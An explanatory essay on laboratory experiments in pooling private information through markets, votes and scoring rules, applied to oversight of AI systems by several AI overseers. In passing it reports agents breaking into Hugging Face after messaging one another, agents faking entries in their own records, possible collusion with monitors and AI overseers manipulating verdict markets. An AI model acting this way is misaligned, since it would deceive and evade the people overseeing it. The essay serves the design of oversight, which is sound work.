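# Laboratory experiments on pooling scattered information, and what they imply for oversight by several AI models

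## The problem: several overseers, each with part of the evidence

Information aggregation is the process by which a group's verdict comes to reflect what its members separately know. Experimental economists have studied it for four decades by giving people different pieces of evidence, letting them trade, vote or talk, and comparing the group's answer with the best answer the full evidence supports. People who supervise AI systems now face the same problem, because the record of what a system did is often too long or too sensitive for one reader. An *overseer* is a human or an AI instance that judges another AI system's output or conduct. An *oversight protocol* is the set of rules for what each overseer sees, what it may say and when, and how the reports are combined into one verdict.

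Suppose a company lets an AI agent rewrite part of its payment software. The new version is running, and three overseers check the agent's work. One reads the code, one reads the server logs, which record what the software did, and one reads the messages the agent sent to staff. The company wants a single answer on whether the change is harmful or harmless.

### Why nobody reads everything

Often no single overseer can read all three. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to message one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had some 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words)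 each, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They left most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that each of these analysis agents could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts.

Longer context windows would help, but a judge has to do more than read the record. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of AI judges on long records of computer use, found that a judge must pick out the relevant evidence and work out what it implies for the user's request. It also found that extra tools improved some judges and made no difference to others.

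Access rights also split the evidence. The METR team worked with transcripts that OpenAI selected, and Greenblatt recalled that the team's understanding of events changed greatly when it received a much fuller set for its third visit. The investigators learned only then that agents had been faking entries in their own records. In the payment company, the logs contain customers' bank details, so a contractor who is allowed to read the code may not be allowed to see the logs.

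Overseers are also limited by their expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that are beyond any single expert and proposes a protocol that uses the weak supervision people can still offer. Human attention is also expensive, so companies ration it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which one of OpenAI's models reads the coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session and selects the suspicious cases for people to judge.

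### Private signals and the pooled benchmark

A *private signal* is a piece of evidence that only one participant has. In the simplest version of the payment case, each overseer's reading produces one signal, "harmful" or "harmless". Before anyone reads anything, the probability of harm is one half. Each signal is right two times in three, whether or not there is harm, and the three overseers err independently.

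Suppose the code reader and the log reader report "harmful" and the message reader reports "harmless". If the change is harmful, the chance of those reports is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. If it is harmless, the chance is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/27. The reports are twice as likely if the change is harmful, and harmful and harmless were equally likely beforehand, so the pooled probability of harm is two thirds. The "harmless" report cancels one of the "harmful" reports, so the result is the same as after a single "harmful" report.

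The *pooled benchmark* is the accuracy that a single competent judge would reach with all the overseers' evidence. Here that judge sides with the majority of the three signals and is right whenever at least two of them are right, which happens 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time. An overseer working alone is right 67% of the time, so a protocol that reaches only 67% gains nothing from the other two overseers. A protocol that reaches 74% has made full use of the evidence, even though it still misjudges about one change in four.

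Averaging the overseers' beliefs gives a probability too close to the starting one, because each belief reflects only one overseer's evidence. After their signals, the three believe in harm with probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which average 56%, while the pooled probability is 67%. Had all three seen "harmful", the average would be 67% and the correct figure 89%. The error is mild, since the average still moves in the right direction, and it can be partly corrected. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, proved that for a broad class of such signals, moving the average away from the starting probability by a fixed factor gives a better worst-case guarantee than plain averaging.

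### Additive and complementary evidence

The signals so far are *additive evidence*, meaning that each points towards an answer and we can count or average the overseers' reports. Counting or averaging does not work at all for a different set of findings.

The code reader finds that the new software skips the fraud check for accounts whose numbers begin with 99. A comment in the code describes these as test accounts, and exempting test accounts is ordinary practice. The log reader finds a payment to a supplier whose account number begins with 99. The payment looks like the thousands of others the company makes every day. The message reader finds a note saying that the update is finished. All three report "harmless", and each judgment is reasonable given what that reader saw. But a reader who had both of the first two findings could see that real money is leaving the company without a fraud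 check.

This is *complementary evidence*: facts that are uninformative or misleading alone and settle the question only in combination. Neyman and Roughgarden give the simplest example, in which two experts each receive an independent random bit and the answer depends only on whether the bits differ. In a version with payments, the exempt accounts begin with 98 or 99 with equal probability, and so, independently, do the accounts that receive the real payments. Harm occurs when the two prefixes match. One overseer learns which accounts are exempt and the other learns where the payments go, but each still puts the probability of harm at one half, whether or not the change is harmful. The best verdict from their reports alone is therefore right only half the time, against a pooled benchmark of 100%. With a hundred possible prefixes instead of two, each honest overseer would always report a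 1% chance of harm, even when the change is harmful.

Economists call the two kinds of signal substitutes and complements, by analogy with goods. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate them with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a glance at the clouds are substitutes because each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Dew point and temperature are complements because each alone is only loosely related to rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

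In the payment examples, the expected squared error of the best available estimate is 0.25 before anyone reads anything. In the additive case, the first signal reduces it by 0.028, the second by 0.022 and the third by 0.019, so each helps a little less than the one before. In the two-prefix case, the first fact removes none of the error and the second removes all of it. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a simpler test that fits both examples. Signals are substitutes if they are independent once the truth is known, and complements if they are independent when the truth is not known.

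Whether evidence is additive depends on the question as well as the evidence. By itself, the payment to account 99 is good evidence that the new software is handling live money, but no evidence that the software evades the fraud check. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any nontrivial signals are substitutes for every decision based on them, and their answer was largely no. So a company cannot sort its evidence into additive and non-additive kinds before it knows the question and choose a protocol for each.

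Current oversight schemes often combine overseers' scores by adding them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a scheme in which several overseers each score a proposed action and a cautious baseline action on a different dimension, such as scope or safety. The scheme then adds up the differences between each overseer's two scores. It doesn't require the overseers to see different evidence, but if they do and each finds its own part unremarkable, every difference is close to zero and so is the sum.

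Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, models an overseer as sorting situations into classes, where it cannot tell apart situations in the same class. He proves that adding a monitor helps the group distinguish more situations only if it separates two that no existing monitor separates. By that standard, a fourth overseer would not help distinguish the four combinations of exempt accounts and payments, because the code reader and the log reader together already do so. But the result describes what someone could tell by combining their observations, and a tally of verdicts does not combine them. Because each overseer in the payment case holds a different part of the evidence, they need to pass on facts as well as verdicts, and the code reader has no particular reason to think that the number 99 is worth mentioning.

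In real investigations, people join the pieces of evidence by hand. To reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, METR's team relied heavily on tracing messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

### What a laboratory adds

Outside a laboratory, it is very hard to tell whether a group has pooled its information well. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) explains that private information in financial markets is largely unobserved, so researchers cannot easily check whether a price reflects it. In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the private information and knows the true value of the asset. If the group gets the answer wrong, the experimenter can tell whether the evidence was too weak or the pooling failed.

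Plott (2001), in *Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets*, describes an experiment in which the experimenter draws one of ten equally likely states. Each participant privately sees three random draws. On each draw, the true state comes up with probability one quarter and each of the other nine with probability one twelfth. Someone who sees three different states knows very little, and someone who sees the same state three times and guesses that state will still be wrong one time in four. But the pooled draws of several dozen people identify the state almost with certainty, and the experimenter can calculate that certainty before the session starts. Participants hold securities that pay two dollars if a given state is the true one and nothing otherwise, so they have a financial reason to identify the true state.

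Besides keeping participants attentive, the payment gives them the goals that the experiment calls for. The experimenter sets how many dollars each outcome is worth to each person, which works as long as people prefer more money to less. Plott calls this technique induced preferences. It can also give a participant a reason to mislead the others.

Researchers can test AI overseers in the same way, and knowing the truth matters just as much there. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. An AI judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults of four types. Those faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text as in the matching clean runs, and it flagged those just as often. Its private signal therefore carried no information about the faults,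 but without the clean runs for comparison, the 76% would have looked like skill. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs.

Experimenters have tried many ways of combining scattered signals into one verdict. In a market, the three overseers would trade a security that pays out if the change proves harmful, and its price would be the group's estimate. In a repeated poll, each overseer states a belief, sees a public summary of everyone's beliefs, and then states a belief again. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, compared a similar process with actual behaviour. In a sequence, the log reader decides after seeing the code reader's decision, and the message reader decides after seeing both. In a vote, the overseers give separate verdicts, which are then counted. In a discussion, they tell one another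 what they found, so the number 99 might at least come up. Advocates, possibly with interests of their own, can also argue before a judge who has not read the evidence, as in AI debate.

### Limits of the analogy

AI overseers differ from paid volunteers in ways that affect nearly every result. A company can use copies of one model as all three overseers, and models from different companies may share much of their training. Either can make the overseers err together, and then the calculation that gave 74% no longer holds. In METR's investigation, for example, the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

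A second difference is that experimenters induce preferences by paying people, who want money, while a model may not care about being paid at all. Developers can use training to reward a model for accurate reports, but this changes the model's goals, whereas a payment appeals to goals a person already has.

We also can't assume that an AI overseer will report honestly. METR's investigators saw no specific case of an analysis agent lying to them, but they wrote that they could not rule it out and might not have noticed. The evidence itself may also be tainted. In an experiment, the signals are honest and their reliability is known, but the payment agent writes its own messages and might alter its own logs. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some faked entries, all small-scale. Having several partial views helps here. Mahran proves that a system that controls one channel can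 hide only what the other channels fail to reveal, provided that someone checks the channels against one another.

Being able to copy a model also helps research. An experimenter can give the same model the code on one run and the logs on the next, with no memory in between, and so vary the evidence while keeping the reader the same. This isn't possible with human volunteers, because they would remember the first run.

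The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lists several of these differences as open problems in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda within the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025. The agenda uses the economics of cheap talk (statements that the speaker can make freely and nobody can check) and of verifiable disclosure (evidence that its holder can withhold but not forge) to ask what a strategic AI would choose to reveal. It notes that the speaker's goals are fixed in most economic models, whereas training can change an AI's goals in response to its past actions, and that an AI aware of this may act to avoid the change. It also asks how to prevent collusion between AI agents and the system that monitors them.

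UK AISI asks "what precise definition or formalisation of independence is needed" for proposals that rely on independent models to work. The answer matters in the payment case, where three overseers who err independently are together right 74% of the time, while three who always make the same mistake are right 67% of the time, the same as one overseer.

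## Trading on private information in laboratory markets

A market can pool evidence that people keep to themselves. Each trader buys when the price looks low given what they know and sells when it looks high, and everyone can see the resulting price. Most of the experiments use a *double auction*, in which traders post offers to buy and sell that any trader may accept. They test the theory of rational expectations, which predicts that the price will settle where it would if all the traders had shared their evidence.

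### How a price could gather the evidence

Suppose a certificate will pay its holder 50, 240 or 490 francs (the experimenters' play money) with equal probability. A trader who knows only this would expect 260 francs on average. Half the traders then privately learn one of the two amounts it will not pay, and the other half learn the other.

Corgnet and colleagues work through the case in which the true value is 50. Traders who learn "not 240" are left with 50 or 490 and expect 270. Those who learn "not 490" are left with 50 or 240 and expect 145. Nobody learns "not 50", but everyone can calculate that a trader with that clue would expect 365. When trading opens, the price may climb to 270, but nobody will pay more. A trader who had ruled out 50 would keep buying up to 365, so traders can infer that nobody has ruled it out. If the value were 240 or 490, half the traders would have ruled out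 50, so the value must be 50.

The higher values take one more step to work out. If the certificate is worth 240, half the traders have ruled out 50 and will bid up to 365, and everyone else can rule out 50 from those bids. Traders who already knew "not 490" now know that the value is 240, and they sell at any price above that. If the value were 490, these traders would have held the clue "not 240" instead and would now be buying, so the bidders can infer from the selling that they are paying too much.

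All this requires traders to reason from other people's behaviour. If they use only their own clues, the most optimistic traders keep buying while the price is below their own estimate and, with enough money, push it up to that estimate. When the true value is 240, the price is then 365. Economists call this the prior information model. They also test a model of extreme caution, in which traders pay no more than the lowest amount the certificate could still be worth. The table gives the price under each assumption, with the plain average of the traders' beliefs for comparison.

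| True value | Traders learn from prices | Traders ignore prices | Traders pay only the sure minimum | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 270 | 50 | 207.5 |
| 240 | 240 | 365 | 240 | 255 |
| 490 | 490 | 365 | 240 | 317.5 |

When traders ignore prices, the market price is 365 whether the certificate is worth 240 or 490, so an observer cannot tell from the price which value is correct. The averages are all wrong too, but they rise with the true value, so in this respect averaging does better than the market.

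These clues are complementary evidence. For a certificate worth 50, the clue "not 240" moves the estimate from 260 to 270, away from the true value. Across all three values, one clue removes a quarter of the expected squared error, and adding the second removes the other three quarters. If real traders reasoned as the theory requires, a market could pool the kind of evidence that a tally of verdicts would lose.

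### Plott and Sunder's eleven sessions

*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988) tested this in three series of markets. The 11 sessions, held in Chicago, Pasadena and Ahmedabad, each had eight or twelve traders, nearly all students. Each session repeated the market over many short periods. In each period, one of three states (X, Y or Z) was true. Half the traders could rule out one of the false states, and the other half could rule out the other.

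In series A the traders exchanged one type of certificate, which paid different people different amounts. In one session it paid some traders 70, 130 and 300 francs in states X, Y and Z respectively, and paid others 230, 90 and 60. Nobody knew anyone else's payoffs. A bid of 170 might come from someone who had ruled out X and hoped for the 300 francs, or from someone who had ruled out Z and hoped for the 230. Opposite evidence could thus lead to the same bid, and prices did not converge on the pooled information. In the working-paper version, Plott and Sunder (1983) also measured how far the certificates reached the people to whom they were worth most, and found that the series A markets achieved on average 47% of the possible gain from trade.

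Series B kept the different payoffs but replaced the single certificate with three *contingent claims*, each of which paid only if its state was the true one. A trader who has ruled out X knows that the claim on X is worthless to everybody, and can offer to sell it at no risk if the price is falling toward zero. If the true state is Y, then once someone offers the X claim for sale, the traders who have ruled out Z can infer that Y is true and start buying the Y claim.

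The records fit this account. In 12 of 18 periods, the first move was made by a trader offering to sell a claim they knew was worthless. Random play would have produced such a move about one time in five. In 15 of the 18 periods, the first move in the market for the true state was a bid. These markets achieved about 90% of the possible gain.

In series C, traders again had a single certificate, but it paid them all the same amount. Prices reached the pooled value too, though sometimes slowly. In one session, a certificate worth 490 traded at an average of 291 in the first period and 449 in the twelfth. In another, the certificate's true values in the last four periods were 240, 50, 490 and 490, and Plott and Sunder recorded average prices of 240, 50, 489 and 489.

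### A failed replication and a design that worked

The successes in these experiments came from only five sessions, though economists have often cited them as proof that markets pool private information. Corgnet and colleagues registered a plan in advance and repeated each session four times, with 144 students at Chapman University. They doubled the exchange rate to adjust for three decades of inflation but otherwise kept the original payoffs, sequence of true states and hand-run auction. The auctioneer did not know which prices the theory predicted.

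The replication failed by the original criteria. Plott and Sunder had judged the theories on prices, on who ended up holding the certificates, and on how much each trader earned, using only the last period in which each state occurred, when traders had had the most time to learn. Across all the sessions, rational expectations did not beat both rival models on these measures. Its price predictions were significantly further from the actual prices than those of the model in which traders ignore what prices reveal.

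In one period of a session with contingent claims, for example, the true state was X, so the claim on X should have traded at 230 francs. Its average price was 215 in the original and 98 in the replication. The claim on Y was worthless, but it traded at 1 franc in the original and 67 in the replication.

Corgnet and colleagues did find some partial successes for rational expectations. With contingent claims, it predicted the final holdings better than the one rival that made a prediction. With equal payoffs, it predicted earnings better than both rivals, but it predicted only that everyone would earn the same, which would also have happened if nobody had traded. Sessions in which every trader had taken part before did no better. The team could reproduce everything except the original set of students, and they suggest that differences in the traders' sophistication may explain part of the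 result.

The published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2022), also reports a design that worked. The new markets combined contingent claims and equal payoffs, which Plott and Sunder had tried separately. In all eight sessions, prices were closer to the pooled value than to the prediction of either rival model. In the 2020 working paper, prices across the eight sessions were on average about 48 francs away from the pooled value and 127 away from the price that would result if traders ignored one another.

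Prices could still be wrong. In the thirteenth and last period of one set of sessions, the claim on the true state traded at an average of 127 francs and was worth 125, but a worthless claim still cost 65. The average error ranged from less than one franc in the best session to 108 in the worst. Corgnet and colleagues ask readers to treat the finding with caution until someone else has replicated it, because their own replication had just overturned an equally clear result.

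Both features may be necessary because prices are hard to interpret with only one. If payoffs are equal but there are no contingent claims, traders who do not know that the payoffs are equal cannot tell whether a high bid reflects good news or a generous payoff. If there are contingent claims but payoffs are unequal, a claim on a false state is worthless to everyone, but the claim on the true state is worth different amounts to different people, so its price is harder to interpret. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

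Like the replication, other market experiments gave disappointing results. In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) estimated from a large number of experiments that prices reflected almost all of the traders' public information but less than half of their private information. The traders could evidently use evidence that they could see, but they had much more trouble inferring what other people had seen.

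Trading itself may hinder the pooling of information. *Benchmarking information aggregation in experimental markets* (Albertazzi, Mengel and Peeters, 2021) compared a market with an arrangement in which nobody traded with each other. Groups of five stated the prices at which they would buy and sell two assets. In the market version, these offers determined the trades and the price. In the other version, a random number determined the price each person faced, and the group only saw what the market price would have been. When everyone had the same public information, both versions ranked the better asset higher at least 93% of the time. With private information, the market did so 65% of the time and the alternative 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the market's prices were further from those that public information produced, and this difference was statistically significant.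 Albertazzi, Mengel and Peeters attribute it to traders who did not adjust to prices at all. These traders did more harm when they had to trade at the price than when they only saw it.

### What experience adds

In the replication, experienced traders did no better than beginners, yet other experiments found that experience was essential. The results of Forsythe and Lundholm (1990) suggest how both findings could be true. As Albertazzi and colleagues summarise them, prices converged on the pooled value when traders both had experience and knew one another's payoffs, and neither was enough alone. Traders who don't know one another's payoffs may be unable to tell which of several things a high bid means, so seeing more high bids doesn't help them much.

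In *Information Aggregation in Arrow-Debreu Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan combined contingent claims with equal payoffs that everyone knew about, and gave traders a harder puzzle. Twelve traders formed three groups of four, and each group was type X or O. Traders saw the types of the other two groups but not their own. They could trade four claims, each of which paid out for a different number of X groups (0, 1, 2 or 3).

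Suppose all three groups are X. Every trader sees two X groups and believes the total is 2 or 3. Because they all believe the same thing, nobody's trades look surprising. A trader has to reason from the bids that are missing. If her own group were O, the other two groups would each see one X and one O. They would think the answer might be 1, and some of them would bid for that claim. Nobody is bidding for it, so the answer is 3. This is the same kind of inference as noticing that nobody buys between 270 and 365.

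In the early rounds, prices showed little sign of reflecting the combined evidence. As traders gained experience, prices converged on the right answer, even when everyone started with the same belief. Yet when Choo and colleagues asked the traders after each market how many X groups there were, most still did not know. A few perceptive traders can move the price to the right answer while the others learn little. Users of such a market should therefore rely on the price and not on a poll of the traders afterwards.

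Experience also helped when no single market contained all the evidence. In Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, four traders in one market could rule out one false state, and four in another market could rule out the other. Neither group could see the other's market. Two or six intermediaries had no evidence of their own but could trade in both markets. After some practice, prices in both markets converged on the truth. With only two intermediaries, convergence took more experience and relied more on offers that nobody had accepted, and the intermediaries earned more than the informed traders.

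This arrangement might suit the payment company, where the code reader may not be allowed to see the logs, because an intermediary who watches prices on both sides needs to see neither the code nor the logs. The laboratory case was simpler, however, because both markets traded claims on the same three states, and everybody knew what those states were.

### Prices that lock in

In all these markets, the combined evidence was conclusive. Evidence about an AI system's conduct usually leaves some doubt, as did the evidence in a market that Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) studied in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*. Eight traders exchanged a certificate that would pay either one dollar or nothing, with equal chance. Over its life there were eight independent signals, each pointing to the right answer two times in three. These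 signals were as reliable as the overseers' in the payment example, and the evidence is additive. A judge who saw all eight and followed the majority, tossing a coin in a tie, would be right 83% of the time.

Shachat and Srinivasan varied how many traders saw each signal and whether the signals came one per period or all together near the start. By the final period, the total evidence was the same in every version. They correlated the average price in that period with the value that the combined signals implied. A correlation of 1 would mean that the price moved perfectly with that value, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

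| Who saw each signal | One signal per period | All signals early |
|---|---|---|
| One trader | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Four of the eight traders | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| All eight traders | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The 0.14 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In those sessions, trading soon settled at one price and stayed there as new evidence arrived. The price ranged from about 40 cents to 89 cents across sessions and had nothing to do with the evidence. It tended to carry over even when the experimenters started again with a new certificate and a new coin toss.

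The traders did use their signals. Everyone began with five certificates, and those who saw a favourable signal ended with 5.9 on average, against 4.1 for those who saw an unfavourable one. Individual behaviour varied widely, but the overall difference was clear. But other traders could not recognise the informed trades. In a typical period one trader had new information and seven did not, and about three quarters of the opening trades were between two people without it. Fewer than half of the informed traders' trades revealed whether their signal was favourable. An informed trader could therefore buy at the customary price without moving it.

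This result is a serious concern for anyone hoping to pool overseers' evidence by trading. The certificate paid everyone the same and was a claim on one of two outcomes, so the market had most of the features that had worked for Corgnet and colleagues. It lacked several holders of each signal, a common starting time, and evidence that was conclusive when combined. The experiment shows that adding either of the first two helps and that adding both helps a great deal, but it did not vary the third. The continuous auction also matters. Prices reflected private information much better in earlier experiments where a market maker used Bayes' rule to update the price after every trade.

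### Traders who want a particular price

In the experiments described so far, the traders wanted only to earn money on the certificates. An overseer might also want a particular verdict, and a trader with that motive could buy just to push the price up. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some of their traders an incentive to do this. The manipulators made higher offers, but the other traders changed the prices at which they would accept a trade, and the market was no less accurate than without manipulation.

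Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) replaced the human manipulator with a computer program that knew nothing about the certificate's value. It bought at the start of each period and sold later. The program raised the average price only when the certificate had its lowest possible value and some traders knew that value exactly.

The difference probably comes from how easily the other traders could discount the manipulation. People who always have a reason to want a high price push it in a predictable direction, and others can allow for that. The program's purchases looked like those of a well-informed trader. Such purchases would be most persuasive in a market where some traders knew the value, and most damaging when that value was low.

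Neither experiment shows that markets are safe from manipulation. Corgnet and colleagues list both among the studies that found substantial mispricing in markets with a single certificate, so prices may already have been too inaccurate for manipulators to make them much worse. An AI system with a stake in the verdict could also hide its motive better than a trader with a predictable incentive, or avoid trading in an obvious pattern.

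### What an oversight designer can set

Page and Siemroth's result suggests avoiding a market where possible. If the overseers are allowed to see a piece of evidence, the designer should show it to all of them, because traders use public information well. A market is worth considering for evidence that must stay private.

The designer also has some control over rewards. They can give every overseer the same reward for the same outcome and announce this in the rules. This makes bids easier to interpret, but it does not remove any interest an AI overseer already has in the verdict.

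The choice of claims matters most when the evidence is complementary. In the two-prefix payment example, the code reader knows the exempt prefix, the log reader knows the payment prefix, and a match means harm. If the only claim pays out on harm, both readers value it at half its payout, so neither has a reason to move the price and it stays at 50%.

Now suppose the company offers four claims, one for each combination of exempt prefix and payment prefix. The code reader can safely sell the two claims with the wrong exempt prefix, and the log reader can safely sell the two with the wrong payment prefix. The one claim that nobody wants to sell identifies the true combination. But to write these claims, the designer must already suspect that the prefixes matter. In the original story nobody does, so nobody would think to offer them.

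Designers also decide who reads what and when trading starts. The natural arrangement for the payment company is to assign one overseer to each source and let each trade as soon as it finishes reading. This is close to the version of Shachat and Srinivasan's market in which prices were unrelated to the evidence. It would be better to have several overseers read each source and to open the market only when all of them have finished. That requires more reading, and if the additional readers are copies of one model, they may share its mistakes. The designer should also keep every offer visible, including those nobody accepts, because much of the information in these experiments came from offers and the absence of offers.

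Experience is harder to provide because laboratory traders learned the true state after every period, whereas a company may never find out whether a change was harmful. The company can still let the overseers practise on cases where it planted the fault, but this helps only if the real cases resemble them. It has little control over whether the combined evidence settles the question, or over how well the overseers work out what other traders know. Better models might be better at working this out, but we can't be sure of that from experiments with human traders. The laboratory traders also got their evidence free, and overseers who had to pay for theirs might gather too little.

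## AI agents trading on private information

In those experiments, people traded with one another. Three AI overseers could hardly run a double auction, because one that wanted to buy might find no seller. A computer program can solve this problem by taking the other side of every trade. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, used such a market to test whether AI models can work out one another's private signals from the price.

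### A program that sets the price

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting their true belief. One such rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The economist Robin Hanson turned it into a market, the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, in which traders take turns and each earns the improvement on the price they found. Suppose a Yes share pays £1 if the answer to a question is yes, and a trader moves its price from p to r. With the stakes that Galanis chose, the trader's profit is

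- 100 × ln(r/p) if the answer is yes
- 100 × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if the answer is no

A trader who believes that the answer is yes with probability q therefore expects to earn

100 × [q ln(r/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The slope of this expression with respect to r is 100 × [q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r)], which does not depend on the old price p and is zero only when r equals q. So a trader who cares only about the present round does best by moving the price to their own belief, q.

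Traders move the price by buying or selling shares. If the program has sold y Yes shares and n No shares, the price of a Yes share is e^(y/100) / (e^(y/100) + e^(n/100)). A trader who finds the price at 0.5 and thinks the probability of yes is 0.75 buys 110 Yes shares for £69. The trader gains £41 if the answer is yes and loses £69 if it is no, so the expected profit is £13.

Whoever runs the program pays for these profits, but the cost has a limit. For a question with two answers and a starting price of 0.5, the program can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or £69, however much people trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that such a program is worth its cost when there are few traders, as there would be with three overseers.

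### When a price can get stuck

A trader who will trade again later might gain by hiding what they know for now. Galanis relies on a theorem by Ostrovsky (2012), who proved that if the security is *separable*, the price still ends at the value that the pooled evidence supports. This holds in every Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no trader could gain by changing strategy alone), whatever the starting price and however patient the traders are.

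A security is not separable if its price can stay at a wrong value because nobody wants to change it. The claim on harm in the two-prefix payment example is not separable, because its price stays at 50% whichever prefixes the readers have seen.

Ostrovsky also gave a test for separability. We assign the code reader a number for each possible exempt prefix and the log reader a number for each possible payment prefix. The claim is separable if we can choose these numbers so that the two readers' numbers add up to more than zero whenever there is harm and less than zero whenever there is none. With two possible prefixes, there are four numbers, and no choice of them works. The harmful combinations, 98 with 98 and 99 with 99, together use each number once, so the four must add up to more than zero. But the harmless combinations also use each number once, so the same four must add up to less than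 zero.

A claim that pays out for only one combination of facts is always separable, so it helps, at least in theory, to offer a separate claim for each pair of prefixes.

### Two puzzles worked by hand

Galanis asked AI agents whether a company's profits would exceed one million. The answer depended on whether sales had exceeded a million in each of countries A, B and C. These three signals were independent, and each was equally likely to be yes or no. Three agents with £1,000 each traded in a fixed order. Each agent knew the rule for the answer and which signals the other traders had seen, but not whether those signals were yes or no.

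The security was separable in all four versions. The last column of the table gives the price after each trader's first turn if every trader moves the price to their own belief and infers everything possible from earlier prices.

| Version | The answer is yes if | Each trader sees | Actual signals for A, B, C | Correct prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are yes | one signal | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
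| Medium | all three are yes | one signal | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | all three are yes | one signal | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes | two signals | yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the easy version, trader 1 sees that A is yes. The answer can be no only if B and C are both no, which has a one-in-four chance, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.75. If A had been no, trader 1 would have set it at 0.25. Trader 2 can therefore infer from the price that A is yes, and sees that B is yes. Two yeses are enough to make the answer yes, so trader 2 moves the price to 1, and trader 3's information doesn't change it.

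In the very hard version, trader 1 sees B and C, trader 2 sees A and C, and trader 3 sees A and B. All three signals are yes. Trader 1 knows there are either two or three yeses, depending on A, and sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been no, exactly two yeses would have been impossible, and trader 1 would have set the price at 0. So everyone can infer that B and C are not both no.

Trader 2 sees that A and C are yes, doesn't know B, and leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been no, Trader 2 would have concluded that B must be yes, making exactly two yeses, and raised the price to 1. Trader 3, who knows everything except C, can infer from the unchanged price that C is yes. That makes three yeses, so the answer is no and the price falls to 0.

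Economists call this puzzle "dirty faces" and logicians call it "muddy children". *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) traces it through two centuries of logical and literary publications. In one version, three girls wear red hats, and each can see only the other two hats. Their teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first girl says that she does not know the colour of her own, so the other two hats cannot both be white. If the third girl's hat were white, the second girl would now know that her own was red. She says that she does not know either, so the third girl realises that hers is red. In the market, a price of 0.5 corresponds to "I don't know".

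### What the markets got right

Galanis ran 3,500 markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from a small version of Gemma that runs on a local computer to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. There were 12 teams of three, of which eight consisted of copies of one model and four were mixed. Before each turn, the agent read the rules, the trade history and its own earlier notes. It also read how various purchases would change the price, so it did not have to calculate this.

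In the median market, the final price implied a probability of nearly 1 for the right answer in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version, and 0.5 in the very hard version. Someone who knew the rules but had seen no signals would have done better in the very hard version, giving the right answer a probability of 0.625, because exactly two yeses come up three times in eight. Each trader's own two signals are misleading in that version, and the typical market did not correct for them.

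In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table compares these with the January markets in which agents received no feedback on earlier results. A market counts as right if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth, and as confidently wrong if that price was within 0.1 of the opposite. The table leaves out the remaining markets, which ended in between.

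| Version | Right, January → April | Confidently wrong, January → April | Near 0.5, January → April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% → 81% | 6% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| Medium | 69% → 100% | 15% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Hard | 44% → 51% | 26% → 19% | 8% → 8% |
| Very hard | 19% → 17% | 30% → 10% | 38% → 66% |

Some agents evidently struggled to turn a belief into a trade, so not all of these failures came from poor reasoning about other traders. In the medium version, trader 3 always trades last and sees a "no" that settles the question by itself, yet 31% of the January markets did not end close to the right price.

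Galanis reproduces part of one easy market in which trader 1 correctly worked out a belief of 0.75. It then bought 534 Yes shares, which pushed the price from 0.5 to about 0.995, and wrote that this was "still below my true belief". Given a belief of 0.75, the purchase would lose about £65 on average. The other two traders each bought 500 more shares at almost £1 each. On its next turn, trader 1 could not tell whether they had good news of their own or had been swayed by its large purchase. The price was right at that point, but little of that was due to careful inference. On average, the January traders lost £46 each, whereas correct play would have earned them £25.

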